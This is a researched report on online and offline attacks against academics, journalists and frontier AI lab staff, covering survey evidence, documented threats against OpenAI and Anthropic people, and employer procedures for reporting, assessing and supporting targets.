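# Protecting researchers from online attacks: what universities, newsrooms and frontier AI labs do for staff who are publicly targeted

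## How online attacks on researchers work, and what an employer can do about them

An online attack is hostile conduct by people outside an institution against a named person who works there. It can include threats, mass abuse, smears, impersonation or doxxing. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach or frighten them. Ordinary criticism does not count, however harsh. Academics and journalists have faced such attacks for years, and universities and news organisations have written guidance on what employers should do about them.

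Some safety staff at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), are similarly exposed because they publish, speak and post under their own names. They work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), safeguards, evaluations, model behaviour or safety policy. Outsiders have already targeted people at AI companies. To judge whether the labs protect these staff as well as a good university or newsroom would, readers need to know how an attack works and where an employer can step in.

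### How an attack unfolds

PEN America's *After a talk on health equity, a cancer researcher became the target* draws on an interview with Christabel Cheung of the University of Maryland, Baltimore, to trace one attack from its beginning. In March 2023 Cheung gave a lecture on health equity for young cancer patients. Shortly afterwards, people who said they were reporters began to phone and email her, but would not name their news organisations. A few weeks later the university's press office sent her articles about the lecture from Fox News and the New York Post, and she found similar ones in many local outlets. Then death and rape threats arrived in her work email. The lecture was routine academic work, and a paper, an interview or a single post can also trigger an attack.

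Online harassment typically starts after a high-profile person circulates a story about the target, notes *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (Doerfler, Forte and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 17 academics, journalists and activists who had been attacked. That person can set off the harassment without threatening anyone, by reducing the research to an accusation that followers act on, and so avoid a platform ban. *Journalists & Online Abuse*, an overview from CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, describes the same pattern in journalism as "mob censorship", in which a political leader or other public figure disparages the press and followers attack individual reporters.

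The people who set off a pile-on have different motives. Nine of the 17 targets whom Doerfler and colleagues interviewed described people who seemed to object sincerely to the research or the researcher. Six described people who wanted traffic, votes or podcast listeners; one of these, according to an interviewee, ran a click farm and sold supplements. Others feared what the research might expose and invented a scandal to stop it. These are the targets' interpretations, since the study included no interviews with attackers. If they are roughly right, a patient public correction might reach a sincere objector but is unlikely to move someone who earns money from the outrage.

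The crowd that follows often knows little about the work. Many join in to win praise from the influencer or from each other, so they attack the researcher's race, sex or appearance, which they can do without reading the research. Much of the harm comes from the volume of abuse. Researchers whose careers began before the internet told Doerfler and colleagues that they had expected the occasional crank letter, but not thousands of them at their homes.

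Some attackers search a researcher's old posts, employers and funding for evidence of bias. Critics of one computer scientist took a screenshot of the grants listed on the scientist's web page and presented it as proof that the scientist worked for the US government. Contact details are easy to find because universities commonly publish office and email addresses. Cheung also found her name on the Professor Watchlist, a catalogue of academics that the conservative group Turning Point USA maintains. The first wave of threats died down, but three years later she still had bursts of harassment after prominent political events.

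The attackers then turn to the employer. Doerfler and colleagues describe dozens of phone calls to an academic department demanding that someone be fired, and campaigns for formal censure or denial of tenure. Interviewees in a study by the ADL, a US organisation that tracks hate and extremism, reported that harassers also contacted relatives and friends. Once the employer is targeted, its response, or lack of one, will show the attackers whether pressure works.

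Some attacks move offline. The FBI had contacted three of the 17 interviewees about a threat to their lives. Others may face "swatting", a false emergency call meant to send armed police to the target's address. Cheung asked conference organisers to leave her full name out of publicity and to book her travel under their names. The stages do not always come in this order (her anonymous callers came before the national coverage), and most hostility ends well before the last one.

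### How common attacks are

The most quoted figure comes from a 2020 survey published by UNESCO, in which 73% of women journalists said they had experienced online violence in the course of their work. Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping point*, repeated the survey for UN Women, the UN body for gender equality, between August and November 2025. They asked 354 women journalists and media workers, "Have you personally experienced online violence in the course of your work?" and 75% said yes. The two-point rise is not statistically significant. The share who reported offline abuse, such as assault, stalking or verbal harassment, that they connected with online violence rose from 20% in 2020 to 42% in 2025.

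Neither result gives a rate for the profession. The survey spread through the networks of UN bodies, press-safety groups and professional associations, and recipients passed it on. Its authors state that the results are not generalisable. Journalists who have been attacked have more reason to finish a long questionnaire about attacks, and nobody can tell from the replies how large that effect is. The doubling of offline harm has the same problem. It passes a significance test, but the test assumes random samples, and these were two different groups of volunteers. The increase may well be real, but part of it may come from who answered. "Online violence" is a broad term here too, covering everything from harassment and gendered disinformation to doxxing and threats.

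The Reuters Institute's *UK journalists in the 2020s* (2025) is based on a survey of a representative sample of 1,130 UK journalists in autumn 2023. The survey asked how often in the past five years they had experienced each of a list of actions related to their work, from stalking and surveillance to hateful speech (the full question is in the Reuters Institute's *The safety threats experienced by UK journalists*). Only 18% had never experienced any. The share who had experienced them at least "sometimes" was 45% for demeaning or hateful speech, 39% for public discrediting, and 16% for other threats and intimidation. The list includes both online and offline conduct, so these figures don't measure online attacks alone. PEN America's *Best Practices for News Organizations* cites a similar US figure from a 2022 Pew study, in which four in ten journalists had experienced job-related harassment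 or threats.

The largest careful study of hostility towards academics, *Tackling hostility towards scientists* (Sokolovska, 2025), presents a German survey that went to 60,000 researchers in late 2023 and drew 2,621 valid replies. It asked about negative experiences related to science communication, and 45% of respondents reported some form of hostility, mostly condescending remarks, doubts about their competence, and trolling. About 15% reported something more serious, such as verbal threats, vandalism or attempts to silence them, and only 2–3% had received threats of violence or death. The survey covers all disciplines and ranks, and the paper calls it representative, but fewer than one in twenty of those contacted replied, so self-selection could have affected these results too. The 45% also includes hostility from colleagues, which falls outside the definition of an online attack.

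Two other surveys found similar or lower rates. Elephant in the Lab's *When scientists are targeted* cites a representative Finnish study in which 30% of researchers had experienced some form of harassment. ScienceUpFirst's *The dark side of public visibility* reports that over 25% of 732 academics who write for The Conversation Canada, a site where scholars address the general public, had encountered toxic comments. *Death threats, phone tapping and stalking* reports a much higher figure for the UK, where 74% of academics surveyed had suffered online harms after sharing research. That survey had 85 respondents, who do public engagement, so its percentage is not directly comparable with the German one. The study's 13 interviews can show how abuse affects a person.

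Judging by these surveys, roughly a quarter to a half of academics have faced some hostility over their work, and a few in a hundred have received severe threats. None of the surveys sampled staff at AI companies, and averages across all disciplines may be a poor guide to their risk. The German study links higher risk to public visibility and politically disputed subjects, and a safety researcher who speaks publicly about AI can have both. This suggests a higher rate than the academic average, but it is a guess.

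### Silence and departure

Many attackers want to silence their target. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same UN Women survey, found that 45% of women journalists censor themselves on social media in response to online violence, up from 30% in 2020, and that 22% do so at work. A quarter said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to the abuse. One respondent, a journalist and community organiser, resigned in December 2023 and described living on rice porridge. The caution about volunteers applies to these percentages too.

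The German academics seem more resilient. In the survey Sokolovska presents, 79% disagreed that hostile acts had made them doubt their public statements, and Elephant in the Lab reports that many scientists in the German research responded by engaging more with the public. Yet 72% agreed that attacks may lead researchers to avoid controversial topics. These answers can be consistent, because a researcher can remain sure of a finding and still decide that the next interview is not worth it. The 72% figure reflects beliefs about how attacks affect researchers in general, which are weaker evidence than reports of respondents' own behaviour.

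Surveys of people still in the job also miss those who have left, a gap that interviews help fill. One professor told Doerfler and colleagues that excellent students had quit the PhD programme because they did not feel up to the battle. Two other interviewees, who were a postdoc and a PhD student when they were attacked, have since become faculty and deliberately avoid the kind of work that drew the attacks. Cheung still does research and speaks, with more planning and security, but she closed most of her social media accounts, including the one through which she had met most of her research community. Partial withdrawal like this seems to matter more for an employer than resignation, because it is harder to notice.

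### What an employer can do

Posetti and colleagues found that among the women in the UN Women survey who had reported online violence to law enforcement, only 10% said charges had followed, and 27% had met reluctance or refusal to investigate. Of the German researchers, 45% did not know how to deal with the attacks. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, herself a target of harassment, argues in Nature's *Harassed?* that universities bear the main responsibility because they employ the scholars and encourage the public work that puts them at risk.

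An ordinary workplace harassment policy will not discharge that responsibility. UBC and SFU's *How Universities Can Better Address Online Harassment*, a policy brief from two Canadian universities, points out that existing policies concentrate on perpetrators inside the institution and on punishing them. An employer can discipline a lecturer who abuses a colleague. It has no such power over a stranger with an anonymous account, so it has to work on the target's side of the problem. The measures open to it, which the brief and Security Management's *How to Support Researchers and Analysts Who Are Targeted Online* describe in overlapping lists, fall into five groups:

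- Reporting and coordination: a known contact takes the report and brings security, IT, legal and communications staff together, so that the target does not have to run the response alone.
- Takedown: the employer helps to get abusive posts, fake accounts and private details off the services that host them.
- Physical protection: security staff judge how likely a hostile person is to act, and guard the target at work, at events or at home accordingly.
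- Legal help: the employer provides or pays for lawyers when the target needs to act against attackers or answer a claim.
- Public backing: the employer states openly that it supports the person under attack.

CNTI concludes that the field needs more evidence on which interventions help most, and for whom. Cheung gave a modest example of good support. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation hired security for a meeting she attended and never asked her to recount the details.

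### Four tests for a lab's measures

A frontier lab may have something that resembles one of these measures without giving the same protection. It counts as an analogue, a measure that does for lab staff what the original does for academics or journalists, only if the answer to four questions is yes:

- Does it do the same job?
- Does it reach ordinary staff as well as executives?
- Can staff rely on it because it is written down?
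- Does it survive a dispute with the employer?

Whether two protective measures do the same job depends on what each one does. A counselling line may help a frightened employee a great deal, but it does not remove a home address from the internet. Guards at the office do not protect an employee at home from attackers who have found the address.

In the British survey, journalists with no management role experienced hateful speech and public discrediting significantly more often than senior journalists did. Legal action was more common among senior journalists, 10% of whom had faced it at least "sometimes", compared with 4% of the most junior. A company that protected only its executives would therefore leave out the staff who get more of this abuse.

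Written commitments matter because informal help depends on whom a researcher happens to ask. The UBC and SFU brief found that researchers often do not know what support exists or how to find it quickly in a crisis, and it recommends that universities publish how to get it. A lab might have a good policy but keep it in an internal handbook, partly because a public security plan also informs attackers. A measure may therefore exist even if a lab's public documents do not mention it, but job applicants and outsiders cannot check.

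The last test is probably the hardest to pass. Three of the 17 people Doerfler and colleagues interviewed had faced discrimination or direct harassment from administrators or department chairs, and seven more were dismayed at how their organisations had handled the attacks on them. One, a professor of queer art, saw a museum remove a work from an exhibition after politicians threatened to cut its budget by a tenth. The museum's head said the removal had saved the exhibition. An employer under that kind of pressure has its own interests, and if its support depends on goodwill, it can withdraw that support just when the attackers' complaints begin to have an effect.

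## Attacks on AI lab staff: the public record

There appears to be no survey of frontier lab staff like those of journalists and academics, so the evidence consists of individual cases. These come from press reports, police records, a court complaint and public posts. Most date from October 2025 onwards, and nearly all concern OpenAI or Anthropic. Such sources are much more likely to include a firebomb thrown at a chief executive's gate than a threat sent privately to a researcher.

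### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users valued GPT-4o's conversational warmth. OpenAI restored it after users objected, then retired it on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Many of the people posting described a relationship built over months of use, or said that no other model could replace GPT-4o.

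The claim that some of these users threatened OpenAI staff rests on one weak source. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025) is a short summary, dated 10 November 2025, of a segment from the technology talk show TBPN. According to the summary, OpenAI employees were receiving threatening messages, and many of the messages demanding the model's return seemed to be AI-generated. It doesn't quote any messages or say how many employees received them. It attributes the account to Rune Kvist, who works for another company, AIUC, so the account would be second-hand. It is only a guess, but the name may be a mistake for "roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee who had posted about GPT-4o four days earlier, which would make the account first-hand.

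The summary also describes a revolt against GPT-4o's withdrawal, which doesn't fit the dates. The model was back in ChatGPT in November 2025, and OpenAI did not announce its retirement until 29 January 2026. No newspaper seems to have reported the threats, and none of the original messages appears to be public. Some staff may well have received threats, since many people were angry and took the change personally, but we don't know how many staff did or how frightening the messages were.

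Wu's large collection of posts cannot settle the question. It leaves out replies and quote posts, where users would normally address an employee directly, and it could not include private messages. Wu sorted the posts by the reasons and demands they contained, without a category for threats.

Mass criticism is better documented. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its GPT-5.1 model, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. Fortune (2026) reported that during a live TBPN interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2026, the host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. This must have been unpleasant for the people answering, but neither report mentions threats.

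Some of the criticism singled out individual employees. On 6 November 2025 the OpenAI employee roon wrote on X that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) quoted the post three months later as evidence of a "Culture of Contempt" at OpenAI. According to the movement, when roon was warned about provoking users, he replied that it was enjoyable. Themovement's press release also named an employee who had published an AI-generated analysis of a customer's tone, and another who had advertised a mock funeral for the model. The movement demanded a signed apology from OpenAI's leadership.

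The press release is partisan but contains no threats, and complaints about what employees say in public are ordinary criticism. But it gave a large, distressed audience the names and account handles of particular employees. A pseudonym may not protect these employees for long. In April 2026, Fortune printed what many people believe is roon's real name.

Hostility towards staff was also most closely connected with safety work in this case. In September 2025 OpenAI had begun switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The complaints on Reddit centred on safety controls like this one. OODA Loop relayed a report that OpenAI dropped GPT-4o partly because it had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm, although the company's stated reason was falling use. If users did send threats, the recipients could have included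 people who work on model behaviour and anyone at OpenAI with a public account.

### Threats from customers and a job applicant

Threats against Anthropic are better documented because the company reports them to the police. It made at least nine such reports in San Francisco in 2026, according to a San Francisco Standard review of police records cited in The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In five of the nine cases, the threat came in a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, or its customer support service.

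In June a customer in Oklahoma who wanted a refund and could not reach a human wrote in an Anthropic support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. A member of Anthropic's security staff found that he had a criminal history involving violence and judged the threat credible, but noted that the company has no office in Oklahoma. The customer later confirmed writing the message and said Anthropic had been right to report it.

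On 29 July another user told Claude about a plan to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat the next day. No attack had occurred by then, and its analyst told police he did not consider the threat credible. In August a user claimed in a chat to have bought a rifle and to have Dario Amodei, the chief executive, "in his sights". The user told the Standard he had been joking.

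These reports are good evidence that the threats were made, since two of the users confirmed them, but weaker evidence of danger. Police officers mostly wrote down what Anthropic's staff told them. In the August case, according to The American Prospect, the company refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. The nine reports are also not a full count, because Anthropic reports threats to police departments elsewhere in the country too.

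Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, draws on a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report about threats to people in the industry. In April, Lin writes, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false identity allegedly posted online threats to harm employees' children. Police classified this as a terroristic threat but made no arrest. The man described it as punishment for the company stealing his work. His grievance was personal rather than part of a public backlash against AI, and Lin gives no sign that he chose his targets for the work they did.

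Also in April, a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office after the employee swiped a badge. He told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". Lin does not report a motive.

### Powerful critics

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, published an essay arguing that even people who are optimistic about AI should be afraid of what AI systems are becoming. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would suit it. He also blamed the company for a rush of state AI laws that he considered harmful to start-ups.

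Sacks's criticism was harsh, and worrying for a company that needs to work with the government. He attacked a policy position and attributed a motive to the company, but he did not threaten Clark or publish anything private about him.

Elon Musk's remark about Amanda Askell in February 2026 was more personal. Askell is a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, and Musk's company xAI competes with Anthropic. He wrote on X that people without children lack a stake in the future. Askell replied that caring about people in general also gives someone a stake. Musk's comment was about her private life and had little to do with the quality of her work, so it was closer to abuse than anything Sacks wrote. But a single disparaging remark is not an online attack as defined here.

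Either post could have started a pile-on, since a prominent person can set one off without threatening anyone. Musk's posts did so in 2022 against Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety. There appears to be no public record of threats against Clark or Askell after these exchanges, but that is only weak evidence that they received none, since neither they nor Anthropic would have had much reason to publicise threats.

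The posts themselves are public, so there is no doubt about who wrote them. What their readers did next is much less certain.

### Opponents of AI

On a Friday in November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because a man had threatened to attack staff there, according to *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026). An internal message linked the threat to someone previously associated with the activist group Stop AI and said he had been to the company's premises before. The threat was against OpenAI employees in general, and how he made it is not public.

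The most serious incident took place on 10 April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested a suspect about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors allege that the suspect intended to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to the headquarters, according to Fortune (2026). Lin writes that prosecutors also say he was carrying an anti-AI document that called for killing people who run or fund AI companies and gave names and addresses. The suspect pleaded not guilty.

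The sources for this case are strong, with accounts from police, prosecutors and the company. The accounts differ on whether the suspect threatened to burn down the headquarters or tried to do so. If the allegations are correct, his motive is also unusually clear. According to Nolan, the document warned that AI would lead to human extinction, and Fortune reports that the same prediction appeared on a blog alleged to be his.

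Two days later someone fired a gun near Altman's home, and police arrested two people. Both Fortune and Nolan report that it is unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman, though press accounts often mention the two incidents together. The shooting should not count as an attack on AI staff unless evidence of a motive emerges.

After the firebombing, Nolan writes, some people online blamed "AI doomers", people who believe AI could destroy humanity. Some safety staff publicly express that belief. They may therefore draw hostility from opponents of AI, for working at a lab at all, and from people who think their warnings encourage violence. So far the public record contains clear examples only of violence and threats against labs and their leaders.

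### The sevenfold rise

Fortune, summarising Lin's article, wrote that threats against AI executives "jumped sevenfold this year". Lin's article covers a shorter period and more targets, reporting that digital threats against AI executives *and data centres* rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. The figure comes from Liferaft, a security intelligence firm whose chief executive also spoke to the Wall Street Journal for its July report.

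The published figure does not separate threats against data centres from threats against people. Data centres have their own opponents, who object to noise, electricity prices and water use, and a threat against a building site in another state is little evidence of danger to a researcher in San Francisco. The figure also covers only about three months, including the April attack on Altman's home, which probably set off a burst of violent posts. The rise may not last, and it does not give a rate for the year.

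Lin's account does not give the starting number, so the sevenfold increase could be from 10 posts to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. It also does not describe the method, so it is unclear what Liferaft counted as a threat, or whether it searched more widely in May than in February. Firms of this kind sell threat monitoring and so have an interest in alarming numbers, although that does not make the number wrong. Together with the incidents described above, the figure is reasonable evidence that threats against the industry increased in the spring of 2026. It cannot show how much the risk to ordinary employees changed, because the count did not cover them.

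In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that "we have experienced threats to employee safety". Companies have legal reasons to be careful about such statements, which gives this one some weight. But the filing does not specify when the threats occurred, how many there were or which employees they concerned.

### How many targets were safety staff

The cases vary widely in severity and in how well anyone can verify them. This list leaves out the gunfire near Altman's home because its target is unknown.

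| Date | Target | Channel | Severity | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Anthropic and Jack Clark, co-founder and policy lead | X | Harsh criticism | Strong for the post itself |
| November 2025 | Unnamed OpenAI employees | Direct messages | Threats, no details | Weak: TBPN Digest only |
| November 2025 | OpenAI employees in San Francisco | Not public | Threat of violence; staff kept indoors | Fair: press reports |
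| February 2026 | Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character | X | Personal disparagement | Strong for the post itself |
| February 2026 | Named OpenAI employees | Press release | Criticism | First-hand but partisan |
| April 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | In person | Firebomb; nobody hurt | Strong: police, prosecutors and company |
| April 2026 | A top Anthropic executive | In person, at the office | Death threat | Fair: Lin, citing the Wall Street Journal |
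| April 2026 | Anthropic employees' children | Online posts | Threat of violence | Fair: Lin |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's office | Support chat | Threat with a gun, judged credible | Good: police records and the sender |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's headquarters | Claude chat | Bomb threat, judged not credible | Good: police records |
| August 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Claude chat | Threat with a gun; sender said he was joking | Good: police records and the sender |

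Eight of these eleven cases involved violence or a reported threat. Three targeted executives, and four targeted a company's offices, its staff in general or their families. The eighth involved reported threats over GPT-4o, and it is not known who received them. None was a confirmed threat against a named member of the safety staff over their safety work.

Askell is the clearest example of a safety employee who attracted public hostility as an individual. Clark also qualifies because he worked on safety policy, but he is a co-founder too, and Sacks mainly criticized the company. In both cases, the documented conduct was criticism or disparagement. The #keep4o movement named OpenAI employees whose posts had angered users, but the public record does not establish that any of them worked on safety.

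Safety staff may receive threats that never become public. If the German survey's rate of 2–3% for threats of violence or death applied to a group of 300 safety staff (a number chosen only for illustration), six to nine of them would have received one, and quite possibly no newspaper would have reported any of these threats. A threat against a famous chief executive is much more newsworthy than a frightening email to a researcher, who may prefer to keep it quiet anyway. The labs presumably keep internal records of such messages, but they have not published them.

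The record supports the narrower conclusion that working for a well-known lab is enough to expose someone to threats. As far as Lin's account shows, the man who allegedly threatened employees' children did not distinguish between people who build models and people who test them for danger. In November 2025, OpenAI told everyone in its San Francisco offices to stay indoors, including any safety researchers at work that day.

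## Reporting an attack and coordinating the response

OpenAI could tell its San Francisco staff to stay indoors in November 2025 because it already knew about the threat. But employers seldom see abuse sent to a researcher in private messages or in replies to a personal account. They find out when the researcher or a colleague reports it. Universities and newsrooms have worked out in some detail what should happen after a report.

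### Who takes the report

The Science Media Centre's *Guidance for research organisations supporting researchers facing online harassment*, published in New Zealand in June 2025, gives one of the fullest descriptions of a university procedure. Under this procedure, one "staff support specialist" runs each case. The specialist meets the researcher as soon as possible, explains what help is available and agrees a plan, then checks that the other departments do what they promised. The guidance advises organisations without a dedicated support team to choose people in several departments to share the job.

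American universities can get similar advice from the Researcher Support Consortium, which Rebekah Tromble and the political scientist Kathleen Searles launched in 2024. According to Inside Higher Ed, its toolkit recommends a form for reporting outside harassment and a standing "researcher support team" of people from IT, communications and other departments who can respond immediately.

PEN America recommends that newsrooms offer at least two ways to report an attack, because some staff will not want to go to their own manager. *Digital Defence*, a guide from the International News Safety Institute, suggests a Teams or Slack channel for reports, or just an email address.

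An employer can offer several ways to report an attack and still have one person coordinate the response. A second channel helps a reporter who would rather not describe rape threats to her boss, and a single coordinator saves her from describing them again to IT, security and human resources (HR).

The German guidelines in Sokolovska's collection name the communications department as both the coordinator and the target's first contact. This makes sense because press officers know how online campaigns develop. But they also protect the employer's reputation, and a researcher whose remarks have embarrassed the employer may not want to go to them first. A second way to report an attack seems especially important where the press office is in charge.

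The first person to hear about an attack is often a colleague with no special training. The Science Media Centre's one-page *Checklist for staff receiving reports of online abuse* (2025) sets out what that colleague should do. If the researcher is in immediate danger, the colleague calls the emergency services and then security. If the abuse might turn physical, for example because someone has asked where the researcher works, the colleague calls security, with the researcher's consent wherever possible. The colleague also tells the researcher that the harassment is not their fault, puts them in touch with the specialist, and checks later that they have a plan.

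Targets also need to know when they will hear back. The International Women's Media Foundation's *Online Violence Guide for the Newsroom*, a template for newsrooms to complete, includes a timeline for reporting back to the journalist. PEN America says staff should also know what response to expect outside working hours. Otherwise, a report sent on Friday evening could sit in a shared inbox until Monday.

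### Judging how serious it is

According to the German guidelines, there are no universal criteria for assessing an attack, but an employer still needs some threshold for involving other people. *A Guide to Protecting Newsrooms and Journalists Against Online Violence* (Stapley, 2022), written for the International Women's Media Foundation, recommends formal escalation only for attacks that could seriously harm the journalist or the newsroom, such as doxxing, threats of physical violence, targeted smear campaigns and threats that may warrant legal action. Other abuse still calls for support, such as informal check-ins and a place where staff can discuss it.

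The German guidelines then suggest asking where the attack is taking place, what set it off, which accounts are involved, how many people they reach, and whether it has spread beyond one online circle or from social media to the press. They advise particular caution when a threat contains private information, such as where the target will be at a certain time, because the danger can then become concrete very quickly. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own, since one message that mentions the target's usual train may be more dangerous than a thousand insults from strangers.

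The New Zealand reporting form collects much of what the assessor needs: whether the researcher knows the abusers, whether they have followed the researcher across platforms or offline, any specific threats, and who else may be at risk, including co-investigators and students at other institutions. Trained staff should check the list of people at risk, since a frightened researcher may not think of everyone. The International Press Institute's *Newsroom structures and support mechanisms* likewise treats a risk assessment of each case as the way to choose the right support.

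The guides differ on how much the reporting form should ask. The Science Media Centre wants it to cover ethnicity, age, gender, sexuality and subject area, because these may affect how likely the harassment is to escalate. PEN America advises employers to collect only what is absolutely necessary and to tell staff which people can see it. Knowing someone's sexuality might improve the assessment, but recording it puts a very private fact in the employer's files. The Science Media Centre recommends getting consent for similar assessments done before any attack, and it would be sensible to make these questions optional during an attack as well.

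Guidance also differs on how much say the target should have. Stapley writes that a newsroom should not take steps such as reporting abuse to the authorities without the journalist's permission. The Science Media Centre's *Advice for staff supporting researchers facing harassment* (2025) gives the employer more discretion. It says that some researchers may feel they do not need help, and that the risk assessment should determine when staff strongly recommend an action and when they require it.

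The target's permission matters because someone who loses control of what happens after their first report may never report again. But a threat to come to the office also endangers other staff, such as the receptionist. A workable rule might let the target veto steps that mainly affect them, such as a public statement, but not a warning to colleagues who are in danger.

### Bringing in the other departments

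UBC and SFU divide the help a researcher may need into seven areas: physical safety, cybersecurity and IT, mental health, media relations, legal support, equity and inclusion, and human resources. Many universities have offices for these areas, but the offices often work separately, and staff in some do not know that the others exist. The targeted researcher then has to coordinate them unless someone else does.

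The brief proposes a permanent university-wide team that would coordinate cases, train staff, track harassment trends, and prepare a response plan and an emergency fund for serious incidents. The German guidelines recommend giving every employee a list of people to contact in a crisis, with a substitute for each. Central departments should also know how to reach them after hours.

A large team can be slow, though, and the German guidelines advise keeping the group as small as possible so that it can decide quickly. Seven offices may all be able to help, but they are unlikely to agree within a few hours on whether to cancel a lecture. The person running the case needs the authority to make such decisions with two or three others.

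The employer should also say clearly what it will not do. The Science Media Centre advises support staff to explain when the institution is responsible for a researcher's safety, when it is not, and how much it will help with finding outside support. This may be unwelcome news during an attack, but a researcher is worse off if she wrongly believes that campus security is watching her house.

Stapley's guide describes two newsrooms that adopted such procedures. Protocol, a technology news site with 50 journalists, asked for help after people attacked a staff member online over coverage of China. Its new policy let reporters take problems to their editors and HR, and Stapley writes that the newsroom then dealt with attacks more quickly and effectively. The Seattle Times, with 170 journalists, assigned roles to the people who respond to severe threats. One of its editors said several staff were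 relieved to know what the newsroom would do.

These accounts come from the newsrooms and the organisation that helped them write the policies. They include no case counts or response times from before and after the policies were introduced. They are a reason to think a written procedure helps, but not strong evidence of how much.

### Keeping the abuse away from the target

Police, lawyers and security staff need evidence. The New Zealand guidance recommends saving abusive messages, with the date, time, platform and username, before blocking the senders. This requires reading the abuse, which PEN America warns can be traumatising and exhausting for the target. It suggests handing the work to the social media team, trusted colleagues or outside supporters, and spreading it among several people so that nobody reads too much.

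IT staff can filter a researcher's work mailbox so that suspect messages go to someone else, who records them. They can also set up an automatic reply saying that abuse is filtered out before it reaches the researcher, which might discourage a few senders. Software can monitor public posts, but it misses posts that do not name the researcher and messages on encrypted services.

Personal accounts are harder for others to handle. The German guidelines suggest that colleagues take turns managing the target's personal email, filtering out hate messages and answering calls. PEN America recommends delegated access, a feature that lets someone else use an account securely. Gmail offers it, but Facebook and LinkedIn offer it only for pages, not personal profiles, and Instagram only for business accounts. Without delegated access, a friend may have to sit beside the target and go through the messages.

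These guides hardly discuss the privacy risk of letting a colleague into a researcher's private inbox, which may contain medical letters, job applications or complaints about the employer. A researcher already in dispute with the employer would have good reason to choose a friend instead. The New Zealand guidance allows this, since the researcher can pick who gathers the evidence.

### Care for the target, and closing the case

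The usual forms of care are counselling, contact with peers and time off. UBC and SFU have HR arrange medical leave and changes to the target's work. The Science Media Centre recommends leave for staff to recover and asks employers to consider the researcher's cultural needs when suggesting a counsellor.

The Science Media Centre also warns against leaving all the sympathy to counsellors. One researcher it quotes was helped most by someone who spent an hour just listening. Another felt less stressed as soon as senior leaders sent a short email saying that the university supported the researcher, a student and their work. The Centre chose these quotations to illustrate its advice, so we can't tell from them how common such reactions are, but both kinds of help take little time.

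Peers can help targeted staff feel less alone. Tromble told Inside Higher Ed that feeling alone was the hardest part for almost everyone she and Searles had interviewed. PEN America points to peer support networks at Reuters and the BBC. It recommends that employers give staff time for such groups during working hours and make clear that peers are not therapists.

Well-meant help can also go wrong. A researcher who gets frequent messages from people they barely know may have to keep reassuring everyone that they are fine. Some people refuse help at first and want it later, so the Science Media Centre suggests offering it again. The Centre objects most strongly to telling targets to get offline. One researcher, who had spent a decade building an audience, described that advice as a slap in the face. A break from social media may still be a good idea, but staff should present it as an option.

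The German guidelines also recommend that communications staff who deal with the hate messages get emotional support and work in shifts. The guidelines suggest preparing replies in advance so that less experienced colleagues can take a turn.

The guides say more about how to close a case than about when to close it. In New Zealand the specialist holds a debrief with the researcher and uses the feedback to improve the process. The German review covers what the person needed, which measures worked, what was missing and what wasted people's time. It takes place once the situation has calmed down, but it can be hard to tell when that has happened. Christabel Cheung, the cancer researcher, still had bursts of harassment three years after her lecture. An employer should therefore keep the file and make it easy to reopen.

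The effects on a career can last longer than the abuse. A researcher who has spent months dealing with threats may publish fewer papers and give fewer public talks that year. The Science Media Centre recommends taking this into account in appointments, promotions and grant applications.

### Help from outside the employer

Some countries have services shared by researchers at many institutions. In the Netherlands, SafeScience offers guidelines and a national helpline for researchers at 14 universities, according to UBC and SFU. The Transfer Unit Wissenschaftskommunikation's *Übersicht Unterstützungsangebote* (2024) explains that participating institutions learn of attacks reported through SafeScience and can then offer support. Dutch journalists have a similar service, PersVeilig, a joint scheme of the journalists' union, the editors' society, the police and the public prosecutors.

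Germany's Scicomm-Support runs a telephone line from 7 am to 10 pm every day. Experienced science communicators answer the calls and can bring in lawyers or psychological counsellors. Wandt and Küter describe the service as free, independent, confidential and, if the caller wishes, anonymous (*Scicomm-Support*, 2026).

Goddar (2025) reported in *You are not alone* that Scicomm-Support had dealt with 89 cases between July 2023 and May 2025, or about four a month. A third needed intensive help, some for up to a year. Most enquiries came from the social and behavioural sciences, though some came from mathematicians.

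This number is small compared with the German survey results. If the survey's 2% rate for death threats and other possibly criminal threats held for all 60,000 researchers it contacted, about 1,200 would have received one. The survey may include threats from many years ago, and some employers handle attacks without outside help, so the difference does not measure how many people stay silent. But it suggests that only a small share of serious cases are reported to the hotline.

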